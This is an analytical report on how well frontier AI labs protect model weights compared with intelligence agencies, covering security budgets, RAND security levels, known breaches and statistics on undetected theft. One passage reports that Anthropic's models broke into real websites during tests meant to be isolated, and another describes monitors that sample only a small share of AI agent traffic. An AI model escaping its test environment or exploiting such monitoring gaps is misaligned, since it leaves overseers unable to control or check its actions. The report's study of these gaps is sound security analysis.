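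Delay is probably the cost that worries executives most. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If a month's delay pushed all that growth back by a month, its quarterly revenue would be almost a fifth lower, a loss of about $3 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because growth also depends on chips and sales staff. But even a tenth of $3 billion would be eight times the engineers' pay.

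The same pressure affects how a lab responds to a suspected break-in. FAI notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. If a training cluster has 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, shutting it down for three days to investigate costs $14.4 million. If the lab does this for every alarm and only one in twenty is real, it spends $288 million for each intruder it finds. A manager with a release date to meet will be tempted to keep the cluster running.

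### Money, pay and old computers

Agencies have bigger budgets than labs, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. The US government asked Congress for $115.5 billion for intelligence in the 2026 financial year, with $81.9 billion for the national programme and $33.6 billion for the military one. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. Agencies spend most of their money on collecting and analysing intelligence, and labs spend most of theirs on computing, so these figures don't measure what either spends on security.

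Labs can also pay more for skilled defenders. Most federal civil servants could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025, and a good security engineer at a lab can easily earn more. Ladish argued that governments have the best attackers but that most of the best defenders work at technology companies. He pointed out that hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI too.

Many government computer systems are old. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the federal government spends about 80 per cent of its technology budget running and maintaining existing systems. Departments usually start planning a budget about two years before they can spend it, whereas Anthropic ordered its security overhaul in April and had finished much of it by early summer.

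But a young company can have old systems too. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had to retire "legacy infrastructure configurations" during its overhaul. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that every company's technical debt, meaning old shortcuts that nobody has fixed, hides significant flaws.

Labs have the best AI tools for finding security flaws, often months before anyone else. Anthropic uses its models to look for ways out of its own test environments. OpenAI plans another security sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, will use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. It has also raised its top reward for outsiders who report a flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That should attract honest researchers, but states can spend millions of dollars developing a single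 high-quality attack.

The advantage from AI may not last long, because open models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. Defenders also have to fix a flaw after finding it, while an attacker can use it at once. The lab does best if it searches its systems for flaws as soon as it has a new model and fixes them before attackers get an equally good one.

Agencies face something like commercial pressure too. After the September 2001 attacks, an official inquiry criticised American agencies for withholding information from one another, and the government pushed them to share more, which let more people see each secret. The CIA's hacking unit put building tools ahead of securing them, even though it had no commercial competitors.

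Externalities can weaken security within a government too. The state as a whole both pays for an agency's security and suffers when the agency loses secrets, but each department has its own budget and priorities. The Office of Personnel Management was responsible for protecting millions of clearance files, and when they were stolen, much of the harm fell on other departments, whose employees the files described.

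### Lack of will and lack of means

Labs could close part of the gap tomorrow, and part of it they can't close at all without help.

| What labs lack | Could one lab provide it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regular security reviews, few accounts with standing access, outgoing traffic blocked by default | Yes, within months | Will |
| Strict compartments and isolated research networks | Yes, but its research would slow while rivals' didn't | Will, and lack of agreement among labs |
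| Chips that protect weights from physical attack | No, chipmakers must design them | Means |
| Government-grade vetting, intelligence from abroad, tests by state hackers | No | Means |

Up to about SL3, what labs lack is mostly will, not money. In 2024, Ladish placed most labs between SL2 and SL3 and thought their existing incentives might get them to SL3, and a few to SL4. The *Financial Times* report from December 2026 still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, even though both had become far richer. If money had been the main obstacle, they should have moved further up the scale, though these ratings are informal and the labs have far more systems to protect than they did in 2024.

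Lack of means is a much better explanation at SL5. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, it said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

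Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that nobody can meet the standard alone, because that makes missing it easier to defend. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. However, RAND and Ladish had reached similar views about SL5 before the change, and neither was defending a company's policy.

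SL4 is harder to classify. A lab could isolate its research networks and restrict what its researchers share, but if it did so alone, it might lose customers and staff to labs that didn't. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the labs' comparatively open research practices help them recruit. A binding rule for all American labs would remove the disadvantage relative to domestic rivals. It wouldn't slow Chinese developers, so American labs would still lose some of their short lead.

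## What do the known breaches of labs and agencies show?

Agencies have lost some of their most closely guarded secrets, including the names of sources and working hacking tools. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a frontier lab has lost weights it was guarding closely. This is weak evidence that labs keep secrets better, because they have held secrets worth a state's attention for only a few years. A theft could also go unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

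### How agencies lose secrets

Most of the known losses at American agencies, and at the departments around them, are of five types.

| Type of loss | Example | What they lost | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy on the staff | Aldrich Ames, CIA, 1985 to 1994 | Names of Soviet sources, at least ten of whom Moscow executed | Sources began to disappear |
| An employee who leaks to the public | Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, 2010 | More than 700,000 military and diplomatic documents | Manning confided in a stranger online, who told the authorities |
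| Theft of hacking tools | National Security Agency, 2016 | Tools for breaking into common software | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered them online |
| Insecure contact with sources | CIA, about 2010 to 2012 | Networks of sources in Iran and China, at least partly this way | The two governments arrested or killed the sources |
| A break-in through a supplier | SolarWinds, 2020 | Emails from the Treasury, the Justice Department and others | FireEye, a private security company, traced a break-in at its own offices |

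The Shadow Brokers case is the closest precedent for stolen weights, because other people could use the tools immediately. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The group published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix that many organisations hadn't yet installed. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack that cost companies worldwide billions of dollars. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

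Insiders caused most of the worst known losses, including the Vault 7 theft from the CIA. Outside hackers have more often broken into ordinary networks, such as a department's email, than into the systems that hold the secrets.

### The intrusions of November 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials thought hackers linked to China were most likely behind several recent break-ins at government agencies. The hackers used an AI tool called Artex, according to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. They got into three sets of systems:

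- one that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information;
- the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces;
- systems at the Agriculture Department, where the attack interrupted payments to farmers.

Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays that officials were quite confident about the CIA system but called Chinese involvement in the FBI breach only likely. The *Times* added that it wasn't clear how serious any of the breaches were.

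Some headlines made these breaches sound worse than the evidence supports. The Jerusalem Post published *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* with a headline about "classified" systems, but the Reuters story beneath it calls the networks only "sensitive". The CIA system was unclassified. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the hack involved no classified networks or information and that the exposure was limited. A source also told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that it hadn't affected classified systems. The two reporters may have had the same source, who may have wanted to play the breach down, but no report has offered evidence against the claim.

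The FBI's database isn't classified either. It holds outstanding warrants and records on fugitives and missing people. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, describes it as a way for local, state and federal agencies to share information. Police officers with no security clearance search it every day. A criminal group called ShinyHunters had already broken into the FBI's job site in September and allegedly taken information about every employee of the bureau. A foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit might find the employee information more useful than the warrants.

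An unclassified system can still reveal secrets. Ben Bernstein, who manages security advisers at the company Huntress, told Starks that the raw material in the CIA system was public, but that an intruder could see what analysts were searching for and so learn what American intelligence cared about and what it was missing. He also said such systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the internet to work. Labs have the same difficulty with their chat services, code repositories and customer accounts.

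A Chinese engineer released Artex over the summer as a tool for defenders, and hackers adapted it. It relies on outside AI models, and its AI agents typically launch many attacks on known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The engineer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate, so finding Artex on a network doesn't identify who used it. Officials still grew more confident that China was involved as they investigated, and Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups use the tool. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such accusations. Reuters couldn't verify the *Times* account.

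Attacks that use Artex are also easy to detect. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that builds hacking tools, said that attackers who use it give up stealth and depth for speed. News of the FBI intrusion broke a day after it happened, whereas the CIA took about a year to learn of the Vault 7 theft. The Artex break-ins are therefore good evidence that hackers can quickly reach an intelligence agency's outer, connected systems, but they provide very little evidence about whether a patient attacker could reach the CIA's classified networks or a lab's weights.

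### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their research, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker hadn't taken any data about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

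Some employees worried that a country such as China could get in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

The breach of OpenAI's forum is the clearest known case of an outsider taking a frontier lab's unpublished methods by hacking. But the public doesn't know what the hacker read, or whether anyone else saw it. OpenAI judged that the hacker worked alone, but it did so without the FBI's intelligence files.

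### The leaks from Meta and Mistral

Two well-known developers have lost control of model weights, but neither was guarding them closely. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let approved researchers download the weights. A week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but within days hobbyists were running the smaller models on their laptops. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version.

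In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on the website Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a file came from.

Both leaks came from people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with a copy of the weights, so nobody had to break in. The leaks are good evidence about the risk of handing out copies, but almost no evidence about the risk of theft from a lab that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells only the model's outputs.

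A break-in at a smaller company is closer to what the labs fear. In October 2022 someone got into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold AI tools for writing fiction and making pictures. The company's source code and private image models soon appeared online, so people do steal weights when they can reach them. But NovelAI was a small start-up whose image models were built on a free one, and its defences can't have been much like Google's.

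### Has anyone stolen a frontier lab's guarded weights?

No theft of model weights from a frontier lab had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. In the known incidents at these labs, Linwei Ding copied Google's documents on chips and software, someone hid a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, and outside researchers got as far as OpenAI's shared code. The December press reports about the labs' weak security, where a theft of weights would naturally have been mentioned, discuss it only as a possibility.

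The absence of a confirmed theft of model weights is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen any than that intelligence services haven't. A criminal would probably sell the weights, demand a ransom or publish them, and any of these would be likely to expose the theft. An intelligence service would have strong reason to run the model secretly on its own computers.

### How well protected are the labs now?

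On the same day as the *Times* story, the *Financial Times* reported that outside security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, where SL4 is the first level meant to stop a state's standard operations.

Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has studied how the two companies protect themselves, said neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' spending on cybersecurity didn't match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

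Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic also said it limits what it publishes about its controls to avoid helping attackers. RAND didn't respond to Reuters.

The objection is partly fair. Assessors who work from interviews and public documents may miss a control that the company keeps quiet about, but they may also credit one that exists on paper and doesn't work, so the true rating could be higher or lower. A reviewer with full access could settle how close Anthropic is to SL3. But Anthropic has itself answered whether it can stop a state, so that answer doesn't depend on RAND's assessment.

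According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report still puts two groups out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of new zero-day flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Attackers often need several in a row, such as one to get into a laptop and another to take control of a server.

Anthropic doesn't promise to stop employees who have standing access to the systems that process weights, which fits the reported rating. RAND's SL3 is meant to hold against an insider with real access but modest resources, so a company that makes no such promise could reasonably be rated at SL3 or just below it, depending on how capable an insider the assessor has in mind.

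Anthropic also has its own scale and calls its current protections ASL-3, which is not the same as RAND's SL3. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that security for the weights matters a lot and is "still stuck at ASL-3". Anthropic says it intends to fund and complete "moonshot" research on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers before its models can automate most AI research. It expects the gap to be hard to close because models are improving faster than defences and may make attackers more capable.

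No public source rates the CIA on RAND's scale, so nobody can say how many levels separate a lab from an agency. But not all agencies reach the top of the scale. The CIA network from which the Vault 7 files were stolen lacked controls that a lab would need even at SL3.

### What 20 years without a known theft would prove

Suppose that frontier labs have guarded valuable weights for a total of 20 "lab-years", for example five labs for four years each, and that every lab has the same chance *p* of having its weights stolen in any one year. The chance of no theft in all 20 lab-years is then (1 − *p*)^20.

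If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of a clean record is 36 per cent, so such a record would be unsurprising. The chance falls to 12 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent, and to 5 per cent if *p* is about 14 per cent. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a theft rate of up to about 14 per cent per lab per year. This is an upper limit and not an estimate, since a rate close to zero would produce the same record.

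If only a share *q* of thefts become public, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *pq*)^20, and the ceiling rises to 14 per cent divided by *q*.

| Share of thefts that become public | Highest yearly rate per lab that fits the record |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| A quarter | 56% |
| A tenth | No limit |

In the case shown in the last row, the record would not rule out any rate of theft. Even if every lab had its weights stolen every year, there would be a 12 per cent chance of hearing about none of the thefts.

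A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and discloses it. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its forum but didn't make it public. If labs notice half of all thefts and disclose half of those, *q*, the chance that a theft becomes public, is a quarter and the ceiling is 56 per cent. The law doesn't yet require labs to disclose every theft. California's SB 53 makes developers report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. A spy service secretly running a stolen model would be unlikely to cause either.

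As far as the public record shows, none of the five agency losses in the table first came to light because the agency's own monitoring caught the culprit. They surfaced when sources vanished, tools appeared online, or an outsider raised the alarm. The labs' record is better in places, since OpenAI's staff found the recorder themselves, but an outsider had to tell Anthropic about its contractors.

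Anthropic's experience also suggests that serious events can go unnoticed. In three incidents, its models broke into real websites during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Thezvi points out that the company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked in a follow-up letter whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

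The automated monitors that Anthropic runs on its staff's use of AI are also uneven. According to ai.rud.is, one of them checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions made through common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other traffic that shows signs of an AI using software. At the lower rate, an AI agent that made 100 requests would have an 82 per cent chance of having none of them checked. This shows that a well-funded lab that takes monitoring seriously can leave large gaps in it, though it doesn't give a value for *q*, because these monitors look for misbehaving models, not for thieves on the network.

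### A clean record may mean that few have tried

The calculation counts every lab-year as a test of the lab's defences, but only years with a serious attempt test them. Suppose a capable state tried to steal weights in only five of the 20 lab-years and failed each time. The record would then be compatible with a chance of success as high as 45 per cent per attempt, even if every successful theft became public.

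It is plausible that so few thefts of model weights are known because few attackers have seriously tried. Free models catch up with most commercial ones within months, and customers can distil the commercial ones in the meantime. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports the government's account of how Chinese companies do this. A state that can get much of a model's ability by buying answers has less reason to devote a year and several valuable zero-days to stealing the weights. If labs succeed in shutting out distillers, or keep their strongest models in-house, attempts should become more common, and the small number of known thefts so far will be a poor guide to the future.

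A clean record would also take a very long time to become reassuring. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a lab's yearly risk of theft is below 5 per cent would take about 58 lab-years without a theft, or nearly 12 years for five labs. If only half of thefts became public, it would take about 118 lab-years without a publicly known theft. By then the models, attackers and defences would all have changed, so the early years would be weak evidence about the risk at the end.

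### Why the agencies' record looks worse than the labs'

A simple count makes the labs look far better than the agencies. Between 2010 and 2019, the CIA and the National Security Agency suffered at least four disasters that became public: the loss of the CIA's networks in Iran and China, Edward Snowden's leak, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7. That is four in 20 agency-years, or one per agency every five years. If labs had lost their weights at that rate, 20 per cent a year, they would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of going 20 lab-years without a loss.

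The count covers the loss of any of the agencies' many secrets, but only the theft of one kind of file from the labs. Suppose each of the two agencies had 100 secrets as valuable as a model's weights. Together they would have had 2,000 "secret-years" in that decade and lost four secrets, a rate of 0.2 per cent per secret per year. That is far below the 14 per cent ceiling for the labs. The figure of 100 is invented, and a single leak can expose many secrets at once, but the example shows that the choice of what to count can reverse the result.

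Counting the labs' losses more broadly has a similar effect. If any substantial loss of unpublished technical knowledge qualifies, the labs have had at least two, Ding's theft and the forum breach, in roughly the same number of years. With numbers this small, the difference between two and four could easily be due to chance. The agencies' total also comes from a decade that people remember because it went badly.

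The agencies' worst breaches have also had more time to surface. The CIA dates from 1947 and the National Security Agency from 1952, while most frontier models worth a state's best effort are less than three years old. The public learned of Ames nine years after he began spying, and of the lost networks in China about five years after the CIA did. If a foreign service had stolen a frontier model in 2025 through a spy who went undetected for as long as Ames, people outside that service might not find out until 2034.

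The records of known breaches leave out the attacks that labs and agencies stopped. A fair comparison would need the number of serious attempts against each and the share that failed, and only the attackers know even part of that.

### Which of the differences can these cases test?

The cases suggest most clearly that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who hold copies. LLaMA leaked within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers, and Mistral's model leaked through a customer. No frontier lab that has kept its weights to itself is known to have lost them. Undetected thefts could explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because the leaks through outsiders happened so quickly and openly.

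The evidence on the form of the secret points the same way but is weaker. The labs' known losses are mostly documents, conversations and access, as one would expect if a large file is harder to steal than knowledge. But the same pattern would also appear if the loss of a file were harder to notice than the loss of a document that turns up in a rival's presentation.

The breach of the CIA's hacking unit shows that security can suffer without commercial competition. The known cases don't show how much competition worsens security, because all labs have faced competition.

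The known cases also cannot show whether lab staff are riskier than agency staff. Comparing them would require knowing how many people at each organisation had access and how many of them betrayed it, and neither labs nor agencies publish the number with access. The value of an agency's legal powers and counterintelligence is just as hard to test, because outsiders cannot count the losses these prevented.

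No public case shows how well a lab can resist a top-priority state operation. The intrusions of November 2026 fell far short of one, because the hackers used widely available software against unclassified systems.

A lab would learn more by hiring experts to attack it than by waiting for real attacks. If skilled hackers made ten independent attempts on its weights and failed every time, the lab could be 95 per cent confident that similar attackers would succeed less than 26 per cent of the time. If one attempt succeeded, the lab would learn which weakness to fix. The researchers who reached OpenAI's code in July ran a small test of this kind, but they stopped at the code, so their test didn't show whether they could have reached the weights.
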